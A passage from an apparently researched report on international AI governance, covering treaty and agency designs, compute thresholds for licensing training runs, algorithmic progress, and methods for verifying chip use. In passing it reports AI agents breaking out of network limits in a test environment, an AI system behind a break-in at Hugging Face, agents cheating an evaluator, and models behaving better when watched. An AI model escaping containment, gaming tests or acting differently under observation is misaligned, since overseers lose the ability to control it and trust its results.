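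The coalition has raised little money. An early appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, raised nothing. The coalition reports total funding of $70,000, made up of $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February 2025 and $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, a donor on Manifund, that October. The total leaves out a further $45,000 from the fund, which Guerreschi announced in mid-2026. Volunteers have worked about 2,000 hours. The coalition has one full-time employee and spends about $7,500 a month. It is seeking $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the following 18 months.

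### Treaties that would stop the work

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, also co-wrote a proposed treaty without a central laboratory. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) has as its main rule a ban on training any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation. Members would also prepare and test emergency plans, open new channels of communication and protect whistleblowers. They would negotiate enforcement later. By September 2026, Miotti was telling governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

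A cap on computation is easier to write down than a safety standard, and a regulator can apply it before a model exists. It would weaken over time, though, as programmers found ways to build more capable models with the same number of operations. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) offers a conditional version, in which the halt would depend on how dangerous AI had become.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, has produced the fullest designs for a halt. Its technical governance team considered both licensing and a joint global project, but rejected them because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including "regulators or an international standards body" (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature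 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A licence certifies that an applicant has met a standard, so it is meaningless if no adequate standard exists. Staff at a joint laboratory would know no more about how to align AI than the companies it replaced.

The strength of this argument depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Scher and colleagues only partly defend their pessimism and acknowledge that experts disagree. They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction, an estimate many experts accept, would be intolerable in any other industry. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or who expects ordinary testing to reveal problems in time, has reason to prefer a regulator and keep the benefits that a halt would give up.

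MIRI has published its halt in two forms, which share most of their rules and differ over who would be in charge.

#### The book's treaty

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. A Conference of all members would decide policy and the budget. An Executive Council of fifteen would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and would rule on violations. As on the UN Security Council, five seats would go to the permanent members and ten to elected ones, but no member would have a veto. A Technical Secretariat under a director-general would do the daily work. Members would fund the agency on a scale adapted from their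 UN dues.

The agency's staff would monitor the factories that make AI chips, track each chip's sale, see it installed in a declared data centre, check what it did there and eventually oversee its destruction. The largest training runs would be illegal, medium-sized ones would need the agency's approval, and small ones would be unrestricted. Runs would become illegal at about a five-hundredth of the size of the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, so no company could legally train a new frontier model. The council could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

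The agency would control research as well as machines, which is unusual. A Research Controls division would sort work on better training methods and chips into research that may continue under supervision and research that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Each country would need a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions. The international staff could interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Lilienthal's consultants balked at a similar task in 1946.

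Superintelligence is nearly impossible to define in advance. The draft describes it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. The draft therefore treats any development that exceeds the limits without the agency's permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report took the same approach to uranium mining.

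In an emergency, the director-general could also change the limits on training, chips and research immediately. The changes would last thirty days unless the council agreed to keep them. This addresses the complaint that treaties take years to amend while AI changes in months. It would also let one official immediately ban a line of research in every member country.

The charter is the most detailed yet written for a single AI agency, but its drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. They expect governments to divide the material among several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons, where separate agreements created the IAEA, limited the spread of the bomb and cut the superpowers' arsenals.

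#### The November 2025 paper

Scher and colleagues keep the limits on training, the register of chips and the restrictions on research, but change how the scheme is governed. Their agreement starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its Executive Council. Other countries with real power over AI development might join the council later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks, but the agreement would also support American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance with their own intelligence services.

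They defend this on the practical grounds that the two countries host most frontier development, no agreement could work without them, and a small council could change the rules quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause on others, they might gain a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in everyone else, first by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and later by imposing sanctions.

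The choice between these forms matters a good deal to the other 190 or so countries. Under the book's treaty, they would elect ten of the fifteen councillors, who could together outvote the permanent members. Under the paper's agreement, they would be asked to give up frontier AI on terms set by two governments. Advocates of an authority usually object that too few people at companies are making the decisions, and the same objection applies to this agreement. However, Washington and Beijing may be much less willing to join a council that could overrule them both.

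Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would also forgo useful technology, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They add that governments could misuse its surveillance of chips and researchers, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. They also concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree, so they describe a sequence of smaller steps, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

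They do not intend the halt to be permanent. They list conditions that might end it, including a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If governments ever pursued such a project, they would need to design something rather like MAGIC.

### The designs compared

None of these designs would put biological or chemical weapons under the authority's control. Scher and colleagues cite biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and defence impractical, and they count misuse among the dangers that a halt would reduce. But MIRI's rules apply to chips, training runs and AI research. They would not cover a laboratory that grew pathogens without AI, or an AI model built to design pathogens if its training run were small enough.

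| Design | What it would license or ban | Who would decide | Biological or chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues, 2023) | Certifies countries, which license their own developers; certified countries bar AI-made imports from the rest | The organisation, applying standards that states agree | Not covered; civilian AI only |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023) | Bans advanced AI development outside one joint laboratory | The consortium's member states | Not covered |
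| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) | Bans training above an agreed amount of computation | The treaty's members | Not covered |
| Three agencies (Guerreschi, 2024) | Global safety standards, enforced by one agency; a public laboratory; certified IT systems | An assembly with votes weighted by population and GDP would write the charter | Not covered; the hope is to provide a model for other technologies |
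| International Superintelligence Agency (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025) | Bans large training runs and some research; approves medium-sized runs; tracks chips | A fifteen-member council and a conference of all members | Not covered |
| US–China agreement (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | Much the same bans, approvals and tracking | A council that starts with the United States and China | Not covered; misuse for biological weapons is one argument for the halt |

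## What would need a licence, and what would an applicant have to show?

An international authority could license a training run, the release of a finished model, a data centre, a firm, or a country's whole system of AI regulation. The choice would determine when the authority could step in and what evidence it would have.

### What the licence would be for

A regulator that licenses training runs can refuse one before there is a model to steal or copy. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, that stepping in any later is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. To contain a dangerous finished model, a government would have to monitor far smaller clusters, and it might never be able to prove to other governments that it had deleted every copy. However, a regulator that decides before training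 has no model to test.

A licence for release solves that problem, since examiners can test the actual model. But it does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, such as the OpenAI research system mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

A data centre licence applies to a building. The operator declares its chips and lets inspectors monitor them. The authority then knows where the chips are, but needs further checks to learn what they are computing. MIRI's drafts require this declaration and monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, in addition to limiting training.

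Licensing a firm would work like certifying an airline. The regulator would review the company's security, staff and record, and could suspend its licence if it found a serious problem. This suits problems that affect a whole organisation, which an examination of one model might miss. It is a poor way to stop a particular dangerous training run, because a licensed firm could still start one.

Trager and colleagues would instead have their International AI Organization certify whole countries. A government would apply, and would have to show that it had the right laws and a regulator that enforced them. Auditors already know how to check such things, and they could start without solving any problem in AI safety. But they would only check that a country applied the minimum standard, which somebody would still have to set. The proposed ban on AI-made imports from uncertified countries also looks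 hard to apply, because a customs officer can see which country an aircraft comes from but cannot tell whether uncertified AI designed a shipment of chairs.

### MIRI's procedure, step by step

The fullest licensing procedure on paper is Article IV of the draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It licenses training runs by size:

1. **Below 10^22 FLOP**, anyone may train a model without telling the agency.
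2. **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP**, the government of the country concerned must report the run before it starts. It hands over all the training code and an estimate of the computation, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The staff can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. They also agree in advance on small changes that the developer may make along the way.
3. **If the agency does not reply within 30 days**, the run has its approval. The agency can give itself more time, as often as it likes, but the country may appeal to the director-general or the council against excessive delay.
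4. **During the run**, the agency may monitor the work and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause to that run, or to every run of the same kind, until it judges that work can safely resume.
5. **Above 10^24 FLOP**, training is illegal. For further training of an existing model the limit is 10^23. A government that discovers an illegal run must report and stop it.
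6. **Exceptions** need the votes of two-thirds of the council, which could allow larger runs under supervision for purposes such as safety testing or medicine.

The definitions close some loopholes in these limits. "Training run" includes fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, and large searches for the best settings. Developers must count their operations either as 16-bit equivalents or as the raw total, whichever is higher, so they cannot lower the count by using less precise arithmetic. Article IV does not settle whether several runs on the same model count together. If they do not, a developer could improve an old model over several runs, each just under the limit.

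More seriously, the draft gives almost no grounds for refusing a licence. Lack of access to the data is one, but otherwise the agency would have to decide for itself what to reject and what counts as worrisome.

Scher and colleagues made the procedure much stricter in their later version. They dropped approval by silence, under which an overworked agency would have let runs through by default. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve each run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, which gives them something definite to look for. Exceptions would no longer need a vote, but either country could veto them. These powers would tempt both countries to block runs to protect their own companies. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the signatures of two foreign governments,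 both of which might have companies in the same line of business.

### How long would a run take?

The limits only make sense alongside the rule about chips, because owners of 16 H100s or fewer would not have to put them under monitoring. The length of a run follows from a short formula:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the developer actually achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure. Sixteen chips then perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, and need 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. The same sum gives the other times:

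| Chips (H100, 40% utilisation) | 10^22 FLOP (must report) | 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training) | 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues put the first of these times at "around one week", which is right only if the chips run at their peak rate. They chose the 10^22 threshold partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. At a slower rate, reaching it takes longer, which makes an accidental crossing less likely.

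Breaking the overall ban with 16 chips would take five years, so secret training on undeclared hardware would be hopelessly slow, as the rule intends. The lower limits are less secure. The owner of a small cluster could pass the reporting threshold in under three weeks with no inspector present, and could break the limit on further training in about six months. A large data centre could break the overall ban within a working day, so an authority that visited once a month would find out too late.

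Five years is also longer than any sensible developer would wait. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money. The longest worthwhile run lasts 1 ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the product of the yearly growth factors for those three things. At present the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency 3-fold and budgets 3.5-fold, so g is 14.4 and the limit is about 4.5 months. In that time 16 chips would perform 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a tenth of the ban's threshold.

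But if a treaty succeeded in freezing chips and budgets and slowing software progress to 1.5-fold a year, a cheat would gain very little by waiting. The longest worthwhile training run would stretch to about two and a half years, and a run that long on 16 chips would get halfway to the banned level.

### How the limits weaken

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. After three years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that now takes 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP that looked cautious when the treaty was signed would by then permit models as capable as those European regulators now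 put in their most serious class.

Threefold may be too slow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to set a limit:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP would match after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches today's largest known run | Time until 10^22 FLOP does |
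|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 | 9 years | 16 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 years | 10 years |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 50-fold | about 10^29 | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |

Ho thinks the evidence is poor. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies often keep their training computation secret, benchmarks go out of date within a few years, and no estimate fully captures improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Some methods have produced absurd answers, such as 30,000-fold a year. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found.

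Other methods do not narrow the range much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling prices of openly available models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and arrives at about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach each level on an index of ability, and finds that it halves every two months. This figure depends on weights the analyst chose subjectively, and a developer who is catching up can learn from models that already exist. Still, this is the rate that should worry a licensing authority, because it describes how soon somebody with a legal amount of computation could copy what once took an illegal amount.

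A ban might slow the decay by itself, because some improvements help less in smaller runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the best-known improvements increase efficiency more in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most measured progress came from scaling up a few such inventions, developers who could not scale up would gain less from them. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion about larger models depends on extrapolating the trend by a factor of 100,000. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which points to better data as a cause, and a cap on the size of runs would do little to slow improvements from better data.

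The authority could keep lowering the limits. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, holding the limits to the same level for three years would mean cutting the ban to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the reporting line to 3.7 × 10^20. A single H100 would cross that reporting line in 11 days. At tenfold a year, the line would fall to 10^19, which one chip reaches in seven hours, and students' coursework would need a licence. This is why MIRI's drafters also want to restrict research into better methods.

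A count of training operations also misses other ways of making a model more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three: letting a model compute for longer when it answers, training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), and fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computation that went into the original model. For a model that took 10^24 FLOP, that is under 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would have to report it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in the same paper, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

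A limit on the computation used to run models would have the same problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that dangerous uses would also come to need less computation, so a limit set to catch them today would miss them later. Barnett is less worried about this loophole, because running a model enough to be dangerous might require a large cluster that inspectors were already watching.

These are good arguments against relying on a threshold for long, but weaker ones against having a threshold at all. A regulator can check a number before training begins, and two hostile governments can agree on what it means. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, and limit computation instead only because nobody can reliably predict a model's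 abilities before it exists.

### What an applicant could show instead

One alternative is to test abilities directly. Examiners set a model tasks that matter for safety, such as breaking into a practice network or giving advice that would help someone make a weapon, and compare its performance with a limit. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the examiners may have asked in the wrong way or allowed too little computing time for a model that would have succeeded on its thousandth attempt. The model may also behave differently in a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they cheated an evaluator in the summer of 2026. Current tests therefore give a regulator better grounds to refuse a licence than to grant one. They also come too late to inform a decision on whether to allow training, although examiners could test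 checkpoints and stop a run partway through.

A safety case requires more of the developer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, who knows the installation best, has to find the hazards and explain why the precautions are enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

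For an AI system, the argument could run in one of three ways:

- The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. This rests on the tests just described, and it gets harder to make with each generation.
- The developer might argue that the model could do harm but that the safeguards around it would prevent it. Outsiders can check this by attacking the safeguards. A safety case for OpenAI's test environment would have claimed that agents could not get past the limits on their network access, and a competent attacker hired to try might have found the hole before the agents did.
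- The developer might argue that the model could escape its safeguards but would not try. Nobody can support this claim well at present. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one could say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in circumstances unlike its training.

A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a release, because the applicant has to predict the abilities of a model that does not exist yet and argue that the containment would hold even if the prediction were wrong. That argument may be reasonable for a run only slightly larger than earlier ones, but it is mostly guesswork for a big jump in scale or a new method.

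Bengio asked for something close to this in his speech to the Security Council in September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI like nuclear power* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Under his proposal, developers would have to show independent experts that a system was "safe to train and safe to deploy". They would need a licence, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and would have to carry liability insurance and report every security incident. Companies that develop or host frontier systems would have to prove to the public that their products would not be dangerous.

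Bengio did not explain how anyone would demonstrate this. Earlier in the speech he told the Council that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to risks they admit are catastrophic. Combined with his licensing condition, this implies that no frontier developer could get a licence now. Bengio says he is confident that people can build AI that demonstrably stays under human control. Until they do, his conditions would amount to a halt on frontier training, a result MIRI reaches in a different way.

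Insurance would be easier to introduce, with the added advantage that an insurer loses money if it believes a false safety case. It should work reasonably well for damage on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, which insurers can price from experience with other cyberattacks. But they have no record of losses to help them price a catastrophe, and not enough capital to pay for one. In nuclear energy, Bengio's own example, Congress capped the liability of American operators in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so the public has carried part of the risk ever since.

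### Can anyone certify that a model is safe?

MIRI rejected licensing because a certificate means nothing if nobody knows what a safe model looks like. Defenders of licensing can answer that regulators often do their job without fully understanding what they approve. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and drug agencies rely mainly on trials. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it is being watched. A drug trial also exposes only a few thousand people before millions take the drug, while the harm from a failed AI trial would, in the worst case, spread beyond the trial.

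A licence can certify something narrower than safety. An inspector can confirm today that a run is below a certain size, that the code uses familiar methods, that the developer stores the model securely and that outside experts have attacked the safeguards. These checks don't prove that the model is harmless, but each removes some ways for things to go wrong. Under MIRI's own Article IV, for example, staff would approve medium-sized runs without certifying that anyone had solved alignment, because models of that size have so far looked harmless.

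The objection is therefore strong against licences for the largest runs, where the abilities are new, but weak against licences for smaller ones. It also doesn't settle what should happen while nobody can show that a frontier model is safe. The developer gets no licence if it carries the burden of proof, but training goes ahead if the regulator carries it. Most national legislation so far has put the burden on the regulator.

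### What national governments require

No Western government requires a licence to train a frontier model. China comes closest to licensing release. Its 2023 rules make companies pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The assessment deals largely with the content a service may generate, and much less with catastrophic risk.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers in those states have to explain what they are doing about the risks, but do not have to wait for permission. The US federal government's pre-release review, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and that the administration's standards for judging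 a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An international authority with no published grounds for refusal would invite the same complaint from every member it turned down.

Several bills in Congress would go further, though none of them is law:

- **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025).** According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a threshold of computation would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. A Republican, Josh Hawley, and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, proposed it in the Senate.
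- **FRONTIER Act (July 2026).** Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits. The bill would also create a public federal register of large frontier developers and their owners, and give them 72 hours to report a serious incident, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, explains. This is the nearest American proposal to registering firms.
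- **"Kill switch" bill (July 2026).** This House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- **Senate draft (September 2026).** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted AI firms to owe a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.
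- **MONITOR Act (December 2026).** Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced this bill on 3 December. The senator's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, promises regulations to ensure oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

Like a licence, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers go to the government before selling a model, but the testing would come at release, after training is over. Three months before the MONITOR Act, Senator Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, where they could see models that never reach the public (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

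Any of these schemes would depend on its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one blueprint for a check before release would bind only as far as CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A world authority would have the same few laboratories to examine, but it would have to compete with them for a small pool of experts.

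### Would licences protect the largest firms?

Critics of licensing have long suspected that it benefits the companies it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company with thousands of staff can pay for lawyers and safety reports and withstand a month's delay, while a new rival may run out of money waiting. The large firms also know most about the technology, so regulators are likely to ask them to help write the standards.

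The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act does this by company size, and Article IV by the size of the training run. This works well as long as the thresholds stay high. Under Article IV, a start-up or university department with only 16 H100s could already have to file reports. If the authority lowered its limits as algorithms improved, the exemption would shrink every year, and the newcomers it was meant to protect would lose it first.

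A ban on large runs would also favour established firms in a way that exemptions cannot fix. Until the halt ended, companies could keep selling the models they had before the treaty, but nobody could legally train a new one to match them. Openly released models would reduce this advantage. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that people would keep using the many that anyone can download. A start-up could build on one of those if it kept any further training under 10^23 FLOP, but it would still be competing against better models.

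Governments have regulated the prices of protected monopolies or required them to serve everyone on the same terms. A treaty could require something similar of the firms it shielded from competition, but MIRI's drafts do not. People who think the alternative is extinction see a few companies' unearned profits as a minor drawback, and they are right if their assumption holds. But the loss of competition may be the scheme's biggest drawback for people who expect ordinary harms that courts and regulators can handle.

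## How could the authority check what is done with AI chips and in laboratories?

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that owners use their declared computers as they claim and that nobody runs large computers without declaring them. For both tasks, inspectors would first have to find the chips.

### Finding the chips that already exist

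Under the draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected, with an update at least every 90 days. The rule would apply to sites much smaller than big data centres, since three standard eight-chip servers in one building would count as a cluster. If a country had too many sites for the agency to monitor, the agency could require the country to merge them.

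Inspectors would then visit and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately, because it requires only cameras to show whether chips leave and access to the buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals on nuclear material as the closest precedent for inspecting hardware in this detail.

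By counting chips, inspectors can confirm that the register is accurate but not that it is complete. To find missing chips, they would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. Those records are unreliable because smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale to get round American export controls, as CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* explains. If even 1% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 went missing, someone could use those 17,000 chips to break the draft's overall ban on training in under two days.

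The 120 days also leave a gap, because the ban would already apply but the agency would not yet know where the chips were. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, close to the number used in the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track. Under the draft, the agency would monitor the production of both processors and memory, including testing and packaging. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, so that inspectors could watch. A factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

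Oversight of AI chips is probably the strongest part of the scheme, because so few companies can make advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's supply and relies on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. However, China is building its own supply chain, so the authority would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well.

The authority could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives within that time must have come from at most 150 km away. Measurements from several servers could show which country the chip is in. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could send the replies from anywhere, and that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop someone extracting it.

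### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Under these measures, the authority would treat chips much as the IAEA treats uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a detailed version in which every advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner could keep it only in a factory, data centre, store or disposal site, or briefly in transit. Chips are easier to control in some ways. Making advanced chips requires a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars, whereas many countries have uranium ore. A hidden stock of chips also wears out, while enriched uranium lasts more or less forever.

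The comparison with uranium accounting fails because training does not use up chips. Someone who makes a bomb in secret has to take uranium from somewhere, and if enough goes missing, the accounts no longer balance. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. After a forbidden training run, every chip is still in its rack with the right serial number, so even a perfect count would not reveal the violation.

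Inspectors can also measure uranium's enrichment, which is evidence of its purpose. Fuel for most power reactors is enriched to about 5%, while weapons use around 90%. Enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, even long afterwards. By contrast, a chip used to train a forbidden model is identical to one used to answer customers' questions, and the only traces of its use are any records the operator kept. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls computing power much more "dual-use" than fissile material for this reason.

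The authority would therefore have to account for time as well as objects.

### Checking what a declared data centre is doing

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

The lower the compute limit, the more completely a data centre's operator must account for its chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the operator would have to explain more than 99.9% of them to rule out a single run above that limit. If the limit were as high as today's largest known run, up to 40% could go unexplained.

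**Power.** Busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones, so an inspector can use a meter to judge how busy they are without seeing any code. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could distinguish training from other work by power use alone if a government was trying to disguise it. Lucid Computing, a start-up that is testing several of these methods, hopes to estimate computation from power to within 10%. That would help catch big discrepancies, but it is over a hundred times too coarse to enforce the 10^24 limit at a site with 100,000 chips.

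**Traffic between machines.** Training usually spreads copies of a model over many machines, which must constantly combine their results. Each copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would exchange about 260 gigabytes a second with the other copies. A machine of 72 chips that only answers questions needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, because it sends and receives little more than text. If inspectors capped connection speeds between these two rates, the chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together.

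Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether traffic between machines could be used to tell training from permitted use. On two machines with two A100 chips each, they trained two small language models, then had other models produce text, pictures and video. Training sent between one and three gigabytes a second between the machines. Producing text averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and producing pictures, the heaviest permitted use, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. An alarm set at one megabyte a second separated training from use, apart from a brief spike when a model first loaded. It also detected a training method designed to communicate less, which cut total traffic a hundredfold but still sent occasional large bursts. An engineering team could install the monitors in a couple of person-weeks, with no new hardware.

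This monitoring is cheap and the test gave a clear result, but the test used only four chips and nobody seriously tried to cheat. The software also ran on the operator's own machines, so an operator could easily make it report false figures. An authority would need its own tamper-resistant devices on the cables.

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use and need little traffic between machines. The draft treaty counts this as training, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not know whether a cap on traffic would prevent it. Until this is known, the method can rule out the traditional way of building a large model from scratch, but it cannot show that nobody is improving an existing one.

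**Re-running a sample.** To tell these apart, inspectors need to know exactly what the chips computed. The most complete public design is by Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI. It would work like this:

1. Splitters on the optical cables copy everything that goes in or out of a group of machines.
2. A simple device turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
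3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed computing room on the site.
4. Two sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each side, repeat the work and compare results.
5. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If the data is missing or does not match, there is an investigation.

Inspectors can save computing time by repeating only a random sample of jobs. If they repeat one job in a thousand, and would recognise a forbidden job in the sample, their chance of catching a violation made up of *n* jobs is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63% for 1,000 jobs and over 99% for 5,000. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

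Nobody has yet built the whole system, though parts of it exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration version of a related network device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips. One technical obstacle is that chips can produce slightly different results for the same calculation, depending on the order in which they add numbers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that at a meeting in May 2026, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

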